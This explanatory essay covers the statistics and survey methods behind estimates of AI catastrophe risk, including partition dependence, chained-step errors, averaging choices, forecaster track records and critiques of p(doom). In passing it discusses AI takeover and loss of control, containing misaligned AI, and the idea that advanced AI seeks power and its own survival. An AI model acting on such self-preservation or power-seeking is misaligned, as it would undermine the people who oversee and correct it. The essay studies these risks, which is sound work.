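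Even a weak tendency to split probability equally among the options can greatly distort a small probability. Suppose a person's answer is a weighted average of an equal split (10%) and their considered belief (90%), and they believe the chance of AI catastrophe is 1%. If the options are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", their answer will be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%. If the survey divides catastrophe into three kinds, three of the four options are catastrophes, and their total for those three will be 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 1% = 8.4%. For someone who believes the chance is 40%, the same change would raise the answer from 41% to 43.5%, a much smaller proportional increase.

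Partition dependence is a bigger problem for people who think the risk is low, because a long list of disasters could make their estimate several times higher. Survey organisers can measure the effect by giving different lists to randomly chosen groups. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities that are equally specific. For example, a forecaster could compare "AI systems seize control of the army" with "companies catch the fault in testing" rather than with "everything else".

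### Multiplying the steps of a story

People usually give an outcome a higher probability when it is split into alternatives, but they can give it a lower one when the path to it is split into steps. Suppose a path has six steps and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance, which makes the whole path 26% likely. If each step is cut in two and the forecaster again gives 80% to each, the result falls to 7%, though the path is the same. A consistent forecaster would give each half-step about 89%, but many people hesitate to give such a high probability twelve times in a row.

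A subtler error is to judge each step without taking in what the earlier steps would reveal. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that three things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Each has a 10% chance if alignment is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard. Before anything has happened, each looks like an even bet, and multiplying gives 0.5³ = 12.5%. But if the first thing goes wrong, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If that goes wrong too, the chance of the third is 89%:

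0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36.5%

The careless calculation is too low by a factor of three. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith words his premises to avoid it, but it's hard to assume that four alarming things have already happened and then judge how likely a fifth is. That may be why the superforecasters' direct estimate of the probability that all of Carlsmith's premises are true was several times the product of their estimates for the separate premises.

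A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. If the main route has a 5% chance and two independent routes have a 3% chance each, the total probability is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 10.6%.

Estimates also differ widely when people follow the same steps. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises got overall estimates that differed by about a factor of a million.

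### Medians don't add up

Most surveys report medians, which keep a few extreme answers from dominating the result. But medians for separate outcomes can't be added, even when the outcomes never overlap:

| Forecaster | AI takeover | Catastrophic misuse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Bo | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Cy | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Mean | 7% | 7% | 14% |

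If two out of three people in a group put the chance of disaster at 20%, adding the group's medians for each type of disaster could give a total of only 2%. The means for each type do add up to the mean for the total. When a forecast is divided by type of outcome, survey organisers should therefore publish the means or, better, everyone's answers, along with the median for the total.

### Bates's 1.6%

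The choice of average matters even more when estimates differ by factors of ten or a hundred. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy, put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if AGI was developed, and offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about the risk from AI. In response, Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gave 1.6% as the best estimate for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

Bates, whose background is in health economics, asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each time picking one person's answer at random for every step and multiplying the six. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across the simulations, converted back into a probability.

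A geometric mean multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root, so very small numbers lower it much more than they lower an arithmetic (ordinary) mean. Suppose a path has two steps, and half of people give each step 10% while half give it 90%. Picking an answer for each step at random produces four equally likely combinations, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%.

- **Arithmetic mean:** (1 + 9 + 9 + 81) / 4 = 25%
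- **Geometric mean of the odds:** about 12.5%
- **Median:** 9%

In a chain of steps, a low answer affects the result more than a high one, because one unlikely step makes the whole path unlikely and no other step can make up for it. Bates is right that this happens and that a single figure hides it. The simulations suggest that the risk is probably either much smaller or much larger than 15%.

The geometric mean is misleading when someone has to act on the number. A contract that pays $100 if the disaster happens is worth $25 on average across the four worlds, so anyone who used the geometric mean to price it at $12.50 would expect to lose $12.50 on the sale. A government that used the geometric mean to decide how much to spend on prevention would make the same mistake. Readers of the essay raised this objection, and pointed out that the arithmetic mean of Bates's results would hardly have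 changed the Future Fund's estimate. That estimate could already have been an average over safe and dangerous worlds.

Bates replied that no average can replace the full distribution, and compared relying on one to making trousers for the average number of legs, which is slightly below two. The average is still the right figure for some purposes, such as an insurer estimating its losses. The distribution is more useful for deciding what to research. If a study could show which of the four worlds we live in, a government could spend heavily only if it was the one with an 81% risk. Bates therefore recommends more research into whether the world is safe or dangerous, especially into whether people could contain a misaligned AI.

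The case for geometric means is stronger when the numbers are different people's estimates of one probability, because the aim is then to combine opinions. Some forecasters use the geometric mean of odds for this by default. But Bates's simulated worlds mix one person's answer about alignment with another's about containment, so they don't represent anyone's opinion, and people who worry about one probably worry about the other. In the two-step example, suppose the same people gave 90% to both steps and everyone else gave 10% to both. Their own totals would be 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers adds two worlds at 9%, which lowers the mean to 25%. When Bates asked people directly for the chance of catastrophe, the average was 23.2%, somewhat above the 18.7% from the separate steps.

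### An estimate that has to add up to 100%

Carlsmith and Bates estimate the probability of one kind of catastrophe and leave everything else unsorted. An entry in a later contest, which the funder Open Philanthropy held in 2023, insisted on dividing up all the possible futures in which AGI arrives by 2070. It took a 26% chance of an AGI-related catastrophe from Metaculus forecasts and a model of when AGI will arrive, then divided it by cause and by whether humanity could recover:

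| | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity cannot recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity can recover | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding. The other 74% covers futures without such a catastrophe. To fill in the table, the entrants built a tree with four forks: whether competition is intense, whether AI improves quickly, whether one system or several lead, and whether AI is aligned. The probabilities at each fork had to total 100%, so making one future more likely meant making another less likely.

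This prevents the error that the Tel Aviv physicians made. It also shows that loss of control makes up only about half of the unrecoverable risk. The rest comes from dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, in which people remain in control of the AI, and an estimate based only on the steps towards takeover would leave it out.

However, probabilities can add up and still be wrong. Every figure in the table is a share of the 26%, so if the true chance of a catastrophe is 13%, they are all twice as high as they should be. Many of the tree's branches are also split close to evenly, such as 60–40 between intense and mild competition. These splits might reflect considered judgement, but partition dependence would produce roughly the same splits in people with little evidence.

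### Forecasters' record on AI

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against what happened, and most have underestimated it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they were already at $100 billion in July.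 Todd himself, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September.

Superforecasters' errors about AI progress are only limited evidence that they are also too optimistic about catastrophe. A forecast of catastrophe combines the chance that AI becomes powerful with the chance that powerful AI does terrible harm, and Todd's results are only about the first. Superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe than AI experts even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, so correcting their errors about progress would leave most of the disagreement.

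Underestimating AI progress and underestimating its danger could still have a common cause. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected society to change slowly, and someone too attached to the way things are might make both mistakes. Active Site's trial is some evidence against this. People have underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but novices with AI did much worse in the trial's laboratory work than forecasters had expected. Todd's results are therefore a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but a weak reason to raise estimates of its effects.

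### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these probabilities altogether. They say there are only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and that all three fail here.

One way to justify a probability is to count similar past events, but there are none for AI catastrophe. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they know how often small ones hit the Earth and can work out how often large ones should. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The last is to trust the forecaster's judgement. But in the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts gave anything from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100, and the highest superforecaster's estimate was about 100 billion times the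 lowest, excluding zeros. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

They add that a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because it can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answered separate sets of questions about events of every likelihood, it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell from a standard score which was better.

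That figure depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, a rough calculation gives about 1,000 questions as enough. Such a test could expose someone who habitually exaggerates the probability of rare events. But the questions would have to be about ordinary events, such as rare floods, and someone who forecasts those well might still misjudge the risk from AI.

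Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published numbers are probably too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also give an unlimited penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to answer towards the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median of that range more natural than the mean, but they acknowledge that, strictly speaking, these rules reward people for reporting the mean. This is the same dispute as the one over Bates's 1.6%, and the mean is the right number for spending decisions.

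Narayanan and Kapoor's most important argument is that a democratic government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and a guess doesn't provide one. Someone told to stop releasing open AI models, for example, could reasonably refuse if the reason given were a probability that nobody can justify. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and use forecasts of things that can be checked, such as AI's effect on jobs.

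One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. The reader also argued that policies should work whether the risk is high or negligible. A government also can't avoid acting as if it had some estimate. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $20 trillion. On cost alone, the rule is worthwhile if the disaster is more than 1% likely without it, so a government that rejects the rule for its cost is acting as if the chance is lower.

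Rough estimates can be good enough for a decision like this. If forecasters put the chance of the disaster between 2% and 12%, they disagree by a factor of six, but all their estimates favour the rule. If their estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, they don't settle the decision, and the government needs other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that extinction is harder to handle this way, because anyone who values the whole future of humanity can make almost any probability seem large enough to justify almost any policy.

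They also say that if governments do use such estimates, they should prefer those from forecasting specialists to those from AI experts, because forecasting specialists have usually done better in past research. But Todd found that AI experts did better at forecasting AI progress.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone, but he too dislikes p(doom). In 2008 he advised people not to turn vague impressions into exact-looking probabilities, saying that "numbers should come from numbers." He has since said that forcing intuitions into probabilities can damage a person's thinking. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

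People who share his doubts say that a number hides the reasoning behind it and distracts readers from that reasoning. One writer leaves probabilities out of posts because about half of the comments would then be about the number.

Others replied that answering Yudkowsky's question also requires a probability. No policy makes extinction impossible, so people have to know whether "prevent" means reducing the chance to 10%, 1% or something else. Stating probabilities as numbers also makes contradictions easier to notice. Someone might say that a takeover is unlikely, that mass death is fairly likely, and that mass death could happen only through a takeover. If they then give 5% to the takeover and 15% to mass death, the contradiction is clear, because mass death can't be more likely than the takeover it requires.

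A reader who works on preventing takeovers finds it most useful to estimate the chance of a particular bad outcome given certain facts about AI and certain precautions. This addresses much of Yudkowsky's complaint, because the estimate shows which precautions the person making it thinks would help.

### Who answers, and what they know

Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on the questions, as the 25% median at a summit for people who work on existential risk showed. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed 1,090 people who work on or study AI, and 111 replied. Their beliefs formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that the risks are overstated and that people can always turn AI off. People in the second saw future AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

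People in the first cluster knew less about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as power and their own survival. Learning about such ideas may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them, and Field's survey can't separate these explanations. It also measured agreement with statements, so it doesn't show how likely either group thinks a catastrophe is. The clusters still help in understanding p(doom), because someone who thinks an off switch will always work has little reason to give a high number, however capable AI becomes.

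Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a much larger survey, in which a University College London team asked thousands of AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% of the 3,718 answers were about existential risk, which is sometimes taken as evidence that AI researchers don't believe in it. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

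The 3% is a share of answers, not a probability. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about losing their job to AI next year, so the 3% doesn't conflict with the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it put existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. If no answer was in more than one of these, they would total 10.4%, almost as much as malicious use. Some of those answers may have had nothing to do with extinction, so 10.4% would also be a poor figure for existential risk. Still, Karanam has good evidence that most AI researchers are mainly concerned about other things.

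### A checklist for a usable estimate

A published estimate of AI catastrophe is much more useful if the people who produce it:

- name the outcome and the deadline, and say what counts as AI causing it;
- state every assumption, and say whether forecasters should treat it as news about the world or as a change that someone makes;
- divide all possible futures into categories that don't overlap, including "none of these", and check that the probabilities total 100%;
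- try a different set of categories on another group, to see how much the answers move;
- compare any chain of steps with a direct estimate, and add the routes that the chain leaves out;
- publish the individual answers, or at least the mean as well as the median;
- say who answered, how they were chosen and how many declined;
- give reasons, and name something that could happen within a few years that would change the number.
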